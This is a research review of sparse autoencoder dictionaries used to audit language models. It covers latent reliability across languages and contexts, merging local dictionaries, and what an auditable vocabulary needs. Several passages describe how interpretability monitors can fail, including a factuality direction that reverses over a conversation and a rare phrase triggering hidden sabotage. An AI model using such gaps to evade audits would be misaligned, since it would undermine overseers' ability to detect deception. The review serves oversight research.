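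Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked. For each pair of texts, Karne computed the overlap at the last token as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either, then averaged it over the layers.

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
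| Language (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | 0.39 |
| Alphabet, wording, language and meaning | 0.13 |

The latents active on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlap three times as much as those active on two unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore respond to something close to meaning.

Karne then selected latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content, such as "political leaders". If the labels were right, these latents should also have been active on the Serbian versions. At layer 16, they were inactive on 15% of English paraphrases and about 21% of Serbian sentences, whether written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. At layer 53, they were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases, but on 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

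The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to the selection, which required latents to work in English and Russian. The selection does not explain the gap between the two alphabets, which is consistent with latents being less reliable on text that is rare in the model's training data. Better labelling would not have closed the gap, because labels from two different language models gave nearly the same results, as did an analysis that included latents with labels about form.

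The misses may not mean that the model lost the concept. Karne notes that a more general latent could have been active instead. The test also used only the last token, so a latent that was inactive there could have been active on an earlier word.

### A small core shared across languages

Other evidence suggests that some latents do keep their meaning across languages. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for latents for informal language in Gemma 2 9B, using words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. In English, for example, "fire" can mean flames or high praise. Because the word is the same in both cases, a latent can distinguish them only by context. For each latent they calculated

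difference = share of slang uses on which it is active − share of literal uses on which it is active

The researchers listed the 100 latents with the largest differences between slang and literal uses in each of English, Hebrew and Russian. At layer 20, ten latents were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists never had more than seven latents in common, and the average was below one.

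Adding the shared latents' average direction also made the model's text less formal, both in the three languages used to select the latents and in six others, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. In those six, the average formality score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. GPT-4o-mini gave the scores, which agreed only moderately with human ratings in the four languages checked.

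This supports using a shared dictionary for some purposes, such as steering. The dictionary is less useful for detection, since most of the latents that distinguished slang did so in only one of the three languages. An auditor who used the English latents to monitor Hebrew text would miss much of the slang.

### Latents that an adjective switches off

If active latents were a list of the properties present, adding a property should add latents and leave the existing ones alone. A yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by putting up to five adjectives before a noun in a fixed sentence. They recorded the active latents on the noun each time and calculated

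lost share = latents active without the adjectives but not with them / latents active without the adjectives

If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 35 of them stay active in "yellow shovel", 30% are lost. Across 200 nouns, the lost share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. The main results come from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, but models with up to 27 billion showed similar trends.

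Some loss seems to happen even when the meaning stays the same. Karne's overlap of 0.63 between paraphrases implies that rewording a sentence replaces about 23% of its active latents, if both versions activate equally many. The lower end of Bolik and colleagues' range may therefore have little to do with adjectives in particular.

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers to see whether the missing latents had been active there. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The test could have missed others because directions drift between layers. On the noun, about 80% of the latents that had been active earlier now had scores close to zero rather than strongly negative ones. This suggests that their directions had faded from the activation, not that the adjective had added something opposing them.

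Absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, is probably not the main cause of the lost latents, because a type of SAE designed to reduce absorption lost them at similar rates. Auditors therefore have a reason besides absorption not to assume that a concept is absent when its latent is inactive.

### Telling three causes apart

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" is inactive on a deceptive email. The label may be wrong, the dictionary may have divided the concept badly, or the model may represent deception differently in emails. Relabelling fixes only a wrong label, and a better dictionary won't help if the model has no consistent representation of deception.

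One way to rule out a wrong label is to test a latent without using its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the latent. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had excellent label scores. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged 79% of the new passages that didn't activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for those that did. So these latents failed to activate on passages where they should have.

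Only about 6% of well-labelled latents did this badly, but the test probably underestimates the problem for context-dependent latents. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often became inactive when the passage was cut to ten tokens on either side. These rules removed 79% of the latents in this SAE, including any that depend on the wider context.

When a latent really does behave inconsistently, training a different dictionary on the same activations can show whether the first dictionary is at fault. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, describes an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 9B with one latent for both the cookies people eat and the cookies that browsers store. Levinson then trained an SAE together with a meta-SAE, the kind of tool that broke down the Einstein latent. The SAE incurs a penalty for each decoder direction dᵢ that the meta-SAE can rebuild from its parts:

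penalty = exp(−‖dᵢ − rebuilt dᵢ‖² / σ²)

The penalty is 1 if the rebuilt direction is perfect and falls toward 0 as the direction gets less accurate, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The penalty discourages latents that blend directions used elsewhere. The new dictionary had one latent for baking and two for browser cookies.

The encoder's only input is the model's activations, so it could separate the two kinds of cookie only if those activations differed between them. The model therefore distinguished the two kinds, but the ordinary dictionary had merged them. The original label, which mentioned both, was accurate.

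The separation is less clean than the labels suggest, though. The old latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the baking latent and 0.88 with one of the browser latents. Two quantities that correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, by at least

0.74 × 0.88 − √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.88²)) ≈ 0.33

The baking and browser latents must therefore be active together on a fair number of tokens. Levinson also says the Gemma results only indicate the method's direction, because the SAEs were not fully trained. Another ordinary SAE, trained with a different seed, might also have separated the two meanings. To show that the model uses the distinction, a researcher would need to remove each latent and check that doing so affects predictions about the corresponding kind of cookie.

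The remaining possibility is that the model's own representation changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B without a dictionary. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for true and false answers to yes-or-no questions, which gave them a direction for factuality. They then measured

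margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means the direction ranks true answers above false ones. When the model was told that it was "opposite day" and given a few examples, the margin became negative. The direction might have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so a new classifier was trained that also had to work on opposite day.

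The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. During a conversation about whether the model was conscious, false answers to questions such as whether it had subjective experiences came to score as more factual than true ones. Answers to general science questions mostly kept their positions. The reversal also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation written by another model, but it was much weaker when the text was clearly a science fiction story. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) lists this work with two other studies in which models reorganised concepts as context built up.

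Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests. If so, one could argue that "factuality" was the wrong label and that the direction tracks what the current character would consider true. A label can always be revised to fit, so there is no sharp distinction between a wrong label and a changing representation. A monitor that relied on this direction would fail in either case. An SAE with a fixed direction for factuality would probably have the same problem, although Lampinen and colleagues did not test one.

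The same kind of classifier could help explain Karne's results. If a classifier trained to detect political leaders in English also worked on Serbian Cyrillic, the model would be representing the concept in a consistent direction that the dictionary had failed to capture. If it failed but a classifier trained on Serbian Cyrillic worked, the model would probably be using a different direction for Serbian Cyrillic text.

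### Dictionaries that take context into account

An ordinary SAE treats each token as a separate example, although neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same topic. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) builds this fact into training. It reserves 20% of the latents for high-level properties such as topic, and trains them to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The remaining latents add details such as grammar.

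An extra term in the loss compares a token's high-level latents with those of the previous token in the same text and of tokens in other texts. In simplified form, where "similarity" is cosine similarity,

loss = −ln(exp(similarity to previous token) / sum of exp(similarity) over that token and those from other texts)

When the comparison includes one other text, similarities of 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other text give a loss of 0.37. If the latents were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors latents that change little within a text but differ between texts.

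On Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, explaining 75% of the variance compared with 76%, and the labels for the two SAEs' latents scored equally well. The temporal SAE's latents were better than the ordinary SAE's for identifying a passage's subject and which passage a token came from, and about as good for identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, the most active latents mostly changed at the boundaries.

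The method also helped researchers find a flaw in a dataset of human preferences used to make models harmless. The responses people had rejected tended to be longer, which the researchers noticed after seeing that latents for formal language and quotations were more active in those responses.

The researcher chooses how long a property should last. In a small Pythia model, comparing each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one improved identification of passages by 11 percentage points but worsened identification of parts of speech by 10. The loss also discourages sudden changes in high-level latents, which could make it harder for an auditor to find a single deceptive sentence in an otherwise honest answer.

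Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the residual stream over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE on the averages instead of on individual tokens. If 50 latents are active per input, an auditor has 25,000 activations to read for a 500-token reply with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged one.

In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick out a turn from a set of ten, it was right 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones,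 which often identified particular words.

These are preliminary results from one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Averaging over a turn also weakens brief features. A feature present at full strength on five of 500 tokens has only 1% of that strength in the average, so a turn-averaged SAE could easily miss it. An auditor could use the turn-averaged latents to choose which conversations to read, and an ordinary SAE to look for brief events within them.

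## Dictionaries fitted to one kind of text, and whether they can be joined

Temporal and turn-averaged SAEs still use one dictionary for all text. Since latents can change meaning between kinds of text, an auditor could instead train a separate dictionary for each kind. Each dictionary would have less to describe, and its labels would have to hold only for that kind of text. The auditor would then have several descriptions of the same layer and would need to know how they relate to each other.

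### A dictionary for medical text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on general text. The medical SAEs consistently explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and their reconstructions damaged the models' predictions less.

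A likely reason is that an SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them where they reduce the average error most. Suppose a latent for glandular fever would reduce the squared error by 10 whenever it is active, and a latent for the word "often" would reduce it by 1. In general text, glandular fever might come up on one token in 100,000, an average reduction of 0.0001, and "often" on one in 1,000, an average reduction of 0.001. Training would favour the latent for "often". In medical exam questions, glandular fever might come up on one token in 1,000. If "often" were as common as before, the glandular fever latent would then reduce the average error ten times as much as the latent for "often".

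The latents that O'Neill and colleagues list fit this explanation. The medical SAEs had latents for glandular fever, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents listed for the same text included ones for "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". Labels for both groups scored above 0.9 out of 1, so the groups differ in subject rather than in how well words describe them. But these are selected examples, and the medical list also includes a latent for the letters "lapse" in "prolapse".

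The comparison matched the number of latents and covered a range of sparsity levels, but it included no SAE trained in the same way on an equal amount of general text, so differences in training procedure could account for part of the gain. Some of the gain may also come from the format of the questions, since about 94% came from a single collection of medical entrance exams and the researchers converted all their sources to one layout. Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million available tokens, which left little unseen text for testing. O'Neill and colleagues report no results for patient records or for text outside medicine.

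They also tested whether the medical SAEs had missed features. They looked for the matrix M that best predicts the reconstruction error from the activation, by minimising

average of ‖(x − x̂) − Mx‖²

If the dictionary lacks a feature that has its own direction, part of the error will lie along that direction, and M can predict that part. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable in this way than Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The test cannot support such a broad claim, because a missing feature for a rare disease would hardly change the average.

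For an auditor, the most important gap in a general dictionary may be a specific missing concept, regardless of the dictionary's average fidelity. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAEs captured refusal when trained on chat data but not when trained on pre-training text.

### How the training text affects stability

Training on narrow text could also make a dictionary less repeatable. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on several kinds of text, with the SAEs in each pair differing only in their random seed. They matched latents one-to-one within each pair and counted a latent as shared if its decoder cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7.

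One kind of text was Pythia's own output, generated from an empty prompt. The researchers expected SAEs trained on it to be the most stable, because it contains only what the model has learned to produce. For comparison, they used three collections of instructions and responses, which should be less like what Pythia learned to produce, because it was trained only to predict text.

| Training text | Shared latents, Pythia 1.4B | Shared latents, Pythia 2.8B |
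|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

General web text gave slightly more stable latents than the model's own output, which did best or joint best among the other kinds of text. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs for five models on two general collections, The Pile and FineWeb, and the general text gave more stable latents in nine of the ten comparisons with the model's own output. Most of the differences were small, and each figure comes from a single pair of seeds. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about 10% of latents were shared between the two seeds.

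The training text also affected how well SAEs worked on other text. The researchers tested each SAE on five collections, including children's stories. SAEs trained on FineWeb, which consists of web pages, damaged the model's predictions noticeably more than SAEs trained on the model's own output. SAEs trained on The Pile, which also contains books, papers and code, did about as well as those trained on the model's own output. If the choice between two general collections can matter this much, a dictionary trained only on medical exams could do much worse on other text.

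### Several small dictionaries and a router

With separate dictionaries, someone has to decide which kinds of text to distinguish. A mixture-of-experts SAE instead learns how to divide the activations during training. It consists of many small SAEs, called experts, and a router that selects one of them for each activation. This saves compute because only the selected expert runs. Ideally, each expert would become a local dictionary for one kind of context.

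Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Redundancy* that experts in the Switch SAE, an existing design of this kind, often learn the same latents. This is easy to explain for features that occur in every kind of text, such as the past tense. If each expert has to reconstruct an activation alone, 32 experts need 32 copies of the past-tense latent.

In their alternative, the router selects at least two experts, and the k highest scores among all the latents of those experts become active. One expert can then supply the past tense and another the topic. A second change amplifies whatever distinguishes a latent's encoder weights from the average in its expert:

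new weights = average weights + (1 + ω) × (latent's weights − average weights)

The value of ω is learned in training, and it always came out positive. Xu and colleagues counted a latent as redundant if its direction had a cosine above 0.9 with another latent's direction, and they report 99% less redundancy than in existing mixture-of-experts SAEs. The experts also became more specialised. When the researchers ran the model on 1,500 past-tense verbs, a few experts handled most of them, whereas the verbs were spread evenly across experts when only one expert was active at a time.

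On layer 8 of GPT-2, the new design had 37–43% less reconstruction error than the next best SAE when 32 to 128 latents were active. But the researchers gave every design the same compute per token, so the new design had 24,576 latents in total and the ordinary SAEs had only 768, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations. The result therefore does not show that experts describe a layer better than one ordinary dictionary with 24,576 latents.

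Although all of these SAEs were trained on web text, the new design had the lowest error in nearly every setting on a set of difficult biomedical questions. Judged by its effect on the model's predictions, however, it was only about as good as the TopK SAE with 768 latents. A router can therefore be used in a specialised domain without being trained on it, but this experiment does not show how it compares with a dictionary made for that domain.

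### One encoder for every input

A general dictionary could also do badly on particular inputs because of its encoder, even if its directions are right. Sparse coding, an older method, has no encoder. Like DictXAI, it searches for the best strengths for each input separately, which is slow. An SAE instead trains one encoder to estimate the strengths in a single step. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the work of training the encoder is spread over all later inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding.

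The earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart shows what the single step can get wrong. For the activation d₁ + d₂, the encoder gave the first two latents strengths of 1/2 instead of 1. A search for the right strengths can start from the same scores and repeat three steps:

1. Reconstruct the activation from the current strengths and subtract the result from the original.
2. Score what is left with the same encoder.
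3. Add these scores to the strengths, and set any negative strength to zero.

After the first pass, the first two latents each have strength 1/2. The reconstruction is half the correct size, so the remainder scores 1/4 on each of these latents, and their strengths rise to 3/4, then to 7/8, and continue towards 1. The encoder already handled the activation 2d₂ correctly, so nothing remains after the first pass and the strengths stay at 0, 2 and 0. The same dictionary now describes both activations correctly.

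O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE encoder cannot recover sparse descriptions accurately in general, even when a better method could. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for several familiar problems, including absorption, feature splitting and dead latents. These problems became much milder when they adjusted the latents' strengths separately for each input, either starting from the encoder's estimate or not using the encoder. Because this takes more compute, they propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, which sorts latents into groups and makes the amortisation local to each group.

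Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that the directions SAEs learn are often wrong too, so an auditor can't fix a shared dictionary just by calculating its strengths more carefully. They used artificial data in which some features never occurred together during training. For example, the training data might combine feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data combined features 1 and 3. SAEs did badly on the new combinations. Sparse coding recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true directions, but not when it used the SAEs' directions.

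The two findings are compatible, because absorption and splitting can become milder without the directions becoming correct. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that sparse coding with a dictionary learned by other means outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight classification datasets they tried.

Local dictionaries are particularly at risk of failing on new combinations. An SAE trained only on medical exams has few training examples that combine medical terms with threats, flattery or computer code, and an auditor may be looking for such a combination.

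### Three obstacles to joining local descriptions

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, argues that one dictionary for a whole layer can fail in measurable ways. Javidnia instead proposes something like an atlas, with a local description for each context and a map from each context to its neighbours.

The main experiment used about 200,000 activations, each with 3,072 dimensions, from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed prose, web pages and computer code. Javidnia sorted them into 128 clusters of similar activations and treated each cluster as a context. Principal component analysis then gave each context the 32 perpendicular axes along which its activations vary most.

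The first obstacle is crowding within a context, which Javidnia calls jamming. It compares the number of active latents with the number of directions that matter for predicting the next token. Both numbers use the same kind of formula, which gives less weight to small contributions. For the latents it is

active count = (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)² / (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ²)

Four equally strong latents count as 4, while two latents with strengths 3 and 1 count as 16/10 = 1.6. If the prediction loss is equally sensitive to two directions and to no others, the number of directions that matter is 2, so four equally strong latents have a crowding score of 4/2 = 2.

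Crowded latents have to overlap. For n directions in r dimensions, the squared cosines between all ordered pairs add up to at least n²/r − n. In the earlier example of three directions in two dimensions, each of the six ordered pairs has a squared cosine of 1/4, so the total is 1.5, which is exactly the minimum (9/2 − 3). Javidnia certified a context as crowded after finding a set of latents that had to overlap and whose interactions all mattered for prediction. This succeeded in 34 to 36 of the 40 contexts tested, depending on the settings.

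The second obstacle is a mismatch between neighbouring contexts. To measure it, Javidnia took the activations that lie between two contexts, wrote them in the coordinates of both, and fitted the rotation Q that best converts one set of coordinates into the other. (Here "rotation" includes reflections.) A second rotation, P, came only from comparing the two sets of axes. P is a proxy for the correct correspondence between the contexts, and

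mismatch = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

where k is the number of axes and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Q and P differ by a turn of θ in every direction, the mismatch is sin(θ/2). The average in Llama was 0.20, which corresponds to a turn of about 23 degrees.

The third obstacle appears when the maps go around a loop of contexts and return to the start. On each step, Javidnia applies Q and then undoes P, which leaves a small rotation if the two disagree. Multiplying these leftovers around the loop gives a total rotation h. If h is the identity I, the rotation that changes nothing, the leftovers cancel. Otherwise, no choice of coordinates makes all the leftovers disappear. The size of the failure is

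loop score = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

Take three contexts with two axes each, and suppose that every step leaves a rotation of 20 degrees in the same direction. The total is 60 degrees, and

h − I = (−1/2, −√3/2; √3/2, −1/2)

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The squares of the four entries add up to 2, so ‖h − I‖ = √2. Dividing by √(2 × 2) = 2 gives a loop score of about 0.71.

The paper gives the range of this score as 0 to 1, but a rotation that reverses every direction scores √2, or about 1.41. A random rotation scores about 1. The average in Llama was 0.554, the same score as a rotation that turns every direction by about 46 degrees.

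Javidnia repeated the test with two other models, and with random axes for Llama in place of the fitted ones:

| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama, random axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mismatch | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Average loop score | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contexts certified as crowded | 34–36 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | not tested |

The scores hardly changed when the later steps of the analysis used different random seeds, but they depended on the layer. In Llama, the average loop score was 0.67 at layer 4 and 0.43 at layer 12. Removing the least reliable maps at layer 16 lowered the average from 0.55 to 0.46, but also reduced the number of independent loops from 84 to 17.

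### What a failed loop shows

These results do not show that a single dictionary is impossible. Crowding is not really an obstacle to joining dictionaries, because it occurs within one context and would affect a local dictionary as much as a shared one. It also depends on Javidnia's choice to measure overlap after projecting the latents onto the few directions along which the context varies most. A dictionary of 256 latents, the usual size in this test, could have perpendicular directions in 3,072 dimensions that still overlap after the projection. The crowding score also does not reliably predict the measured overlap, with a correlation of 0.63 in Llama but 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma.

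The mismatch and loop scores are also limited because they describe principal component axes, not the latents of an SAE. All the contexts share one activation space, so if each context kept all 3,072 axes, converting between their coordinates would be exact. Q would equal P, the mismatch would be zero and every loop would close. The measured mismatch therefore comes almost entirely from the parts of the activations that the 32 axes leave out.

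If we translate between small local coordinate systems around a loop of contexts, we may not get back the coordinates we started with, even when one dictionary describes the whole layer exactly. Suppose a layer represents colour, shape and size in three perpendicular directions, so a dictionary with three latents describes it perfectly. Only colour and shape vary in context A, only shape and size in context B, and only size and colour in context C. Each context gets two axes, and each map between contexts has to be a rotation that uses both.

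- From A to B, shape stays shape, so colour has to become size.
- From B to C, size stays size, so shape has to become colour.
- From C to A, colour stays colour, so size has to become shape.

After one trip around the loop, colour and shape have swapped places. This example follows the maps themselves, while Javidnia's method follows the differences between the maps and a proxy, but both force every axis in one context onto the axes of the next. Javidnia acknowledges that the mismatch depends on the proxy, and that a failed loop rules out consistent coordinates only for the fitted maps.

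The loop score also depends on which way each principal axis points, which principal component analysis leaves arbitrary. Each leftover rotation is written in the coordinates of the context where its step starts, but the calculation multiplies the rotations as if all the contexts used the same coordinates. In the 20-degree example, reversing one axis in the second context would change that context's leftover rotation from 20 to −20 degrees. The total would fall from 60 degrees to 20, and the loop score from 0.71 to 0.25, even though the model and the contexts had not changed. Multiplying the fitted maps Q around the loop, without the proxy, would avoid this problem.

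Even without it, the loop score might add little to the mismatch score. If the leftovers on different steps were unrelated, a four-step loop with Llama's average mismatch would score about 0.54, close to the measured average. So the failure to cancel could simply be the accumulated error of several imperfect maps.

Neighbouring contexts agree much better with the fitted axes than with random ones, so the fitted axes do capture something real. A more informative control would use artificial activations built from one known dictionary. If the loops failed to close there too, the score could not be evidence against a shared dictionary.

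### Listing all the latents together

In one sense, local dictionaries for the same layer can always be joined into a larger global dictionary, because their decoder directions are all vectors in the same activation space and an auditor can put them in a single list. If each of Javidnia's 128 contexts had its own dictionary of 256 latents, the list would have 32,768 latents. The combined dictionary would reconstruct every activation exactly as well as the local ones if it had one extra latent per context to supply the offset, and a rule that allowed only the current context's latents to be active. A mixture-of-experts SAE already has this form, with the router as the rule.

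The medical experiment leaves open the practical question of how many latents the combined dictionary needs and how many of them are copies. O'Neill and colleagues compared a medical SAE with a general SAE of the same size, but an auditor who needs 20 domains would train 20 such dictionaries. At 16,384 latents each, that is 327,680 latents, so the fair comparison would be with a general SAE of that size. The larger SAE might have room for a latent for glandular fever as well as one for "often".

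Duplicate latents cause more trouble than the extra length of a joined dictionary. If a medical and a legal dictionary each have a latent for negation, and their directions have a cosine of 0.95, swapping one for the other at strength 1 changes the reconstruction by a squared length of only 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. Without the rule about contexts, an encoder could use either latent for nearly the same activation, the instability that Nelson and colleagues' condition is meant to exclude. The rule makes the description of each activation more definite, but the auditor has to recognise that the two latents mean the same thing before making a claim about both contexts.

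Duplicate latents are easier to remove within one layer than between layers or models, because the auditor can compare decoder directions without a chain of maps whose errors accumulate. The auditor could also insert latents from a local dictionary into a general one, as Leask and colleagues did with dictionaries of different sizes, and keep only those that reduce the reconstruction error.

Some latents would be hard to handle this way. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 could be the same feature learned twice with some error, in which case keeping both would suggest a difference that doesn't exist. They could also be two features that the model uses differently in medicine and law, and merging them would then hide that difference.

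None of these studies compared local and shared dictionaries on equal terms. To do so, researchers could train a small SAE on each cluster of activations and one large SAE on all of them, using the same tokens and the same total number of latents. They would then compare reconstruction error on unseen text from each cluster and count the local latents with no counterpart in the large dictionary. Repeating the training with other seeds would give a baseline for that count.

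## What an audit needs from its vocabulary

A fair comparison of reconstruction error would show whether local or shared dictionaries describe a layer more accurately. But an auditor also has to make claims that other people can check. An accurate dictionary is little help with this if nobody else can reproduce its latents, or if it has more of them than anyone can read. An auditable vocabulary has to meet five requirements:

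- Coverage: it includes what the model computes, even if the model computes it rarely.
- Comparability: an entry means the same thing at different layers and in different versions of the model.
- Reproducibility: a second auditor who examines the same model reaches the same conclusion.
- Valid labels: each label is accurate on the text where the auditor applies it, and not only on the text where someone tested it.
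- Review load: people can check the entries in the time they have.

These requirements can conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that a faithful description of a model can be too large to understand, while one small enough for people to read may be incomplete.

### Coverage, labels and review load

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a formal version of coverage. Let X be a model's input, Y its output and C a smaller set of concepts. The concepts lose nothing relevant if

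I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; C) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y.

Even a small approximation error can matter in a safety audit. Suppose a model approves half of all requests and refuses the other half, except that a rare phrase makes it sabotage one request in 10,000. A set of concepts that predicts approval and refusal perfectly but omits the phrase still keeps more than 99.8% of the information about the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that a circuit that explains average behaviour may miss a pathway that is active only on adversarial or unusual prompts.

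Barbiero and colleagues treat a label as a translation from the model's terms into a person's. A translation is sound if both terms pick out the same objects. For example, the Latin "rubrum" is a sound translation of "red", but "unum", which means "one", is not. An auditor can only check soundness on particular objects, so a label that is sound for English text may not be sound for Serbian text.

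*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a latent's recall, the share of a concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. The usual labelling procedure starts from passages where the latent is active, so it misses passages where the concept occurs but the latent is inactive.

A small set of concepts can reduce the number of checks an audit needs. Checking a model on every possible image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10³⁰. If 20 yes-or-no concepts contained everything relevant, 2²⁰ checks would be enough, or about a million. Barbiero and colleagues prove that such a reduction is possible only if the concepts lose no relevant information and their labels are sound. Checking a short list with gaps or wrong labels is less work, but it doesn't verify the model.

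### Whether two auditors agree

Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity* that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to file documents describing the systems' general logic. Mahale tested whether current interpretability methods could supply a stable description.

The test used GPT-2 small on a standard task, completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In this study, a circuit is a set of connections between the model's attention heads and MLPs that is supposed to explain the behaviour. Finding one involves many choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published choices, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement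 about which layers were responsible and how many components took part.

Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers. The next, at 28%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if enough of the reasonable analyses produce it. Even the most lenient threshold was 80%, which no statement met. Requiring the same scoring metric reduced disagreement only from 73% to 59%. When Mahale ignored circuit size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible.

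The study covers one task in one small model, and just over half of the circuits came from one of the four scoring metrics. But all the analyses used the same vocabulary, the model's own heads and MLPs, and their results still differed. So a shared dictionary would remove the need to match latents, which is one source of disagreement, but leave the other sources.

Lan and colleagues describe a similar case in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

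Reproducibility is especially important when outsiders can't see the data. As Song and colleagues point out, a developer might train a dictionary on private text and publish only the latents and their labels. A latent that reappears in several runs is less likely to be an accident of one run, but outsiders would have to trust the developer to report every run.

### The argument for a shared dictionary

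Elhage and colleagues hope that a list of all a model's features would help show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. The list could also expose dangers nobody had thought to look for. Researchers call this goal enumerative safety, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes it as "an ambitious dream".

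The argument for a shared dictionary can start from this hope:

1. Auditors want to be able to claim that a model never does certain things.
2. A complete list of features would let them check such a claim.
3. Separate lists for each layer, context or version are enough only if the auditor knows which entries correspond.
4. One dictionary can contain what the separate lists contain.
5. Auditors should therefore use one dictionary.

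Without looking inside a model, an auditor can support the weaker claim that it rarely misbehaves. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is below about three in 10,000. But a model that answers a million prompts a day could still give up to about 300 harmful answers daily. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random. The stronger claim is therefore worth pursuing, even if nobody can yet support it.

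Elhage and colleagues note that a model that understands novels and news has to represent deception, so finding a deception feature does not show that the model deceives. They suggest the narrower claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. A list of features is still useful for this, because an auditor can't check what every deception feature does without knowing which features there are. But the work grows quickly when the auditor has to consider how features interact. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Bricken and colleagues see no way to search or list a model's internal states unless those states can be broken down into independent parts that people can understand separately.

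The list would also have to be complete, and no existing dictionary is. An auditor could instead claim only that none of the listed features does X and that the part of the activations outside the dictionary has little effect on the output. This is more honest, but an effect that is small on average could still include sabotage triggered by a rare phrase.

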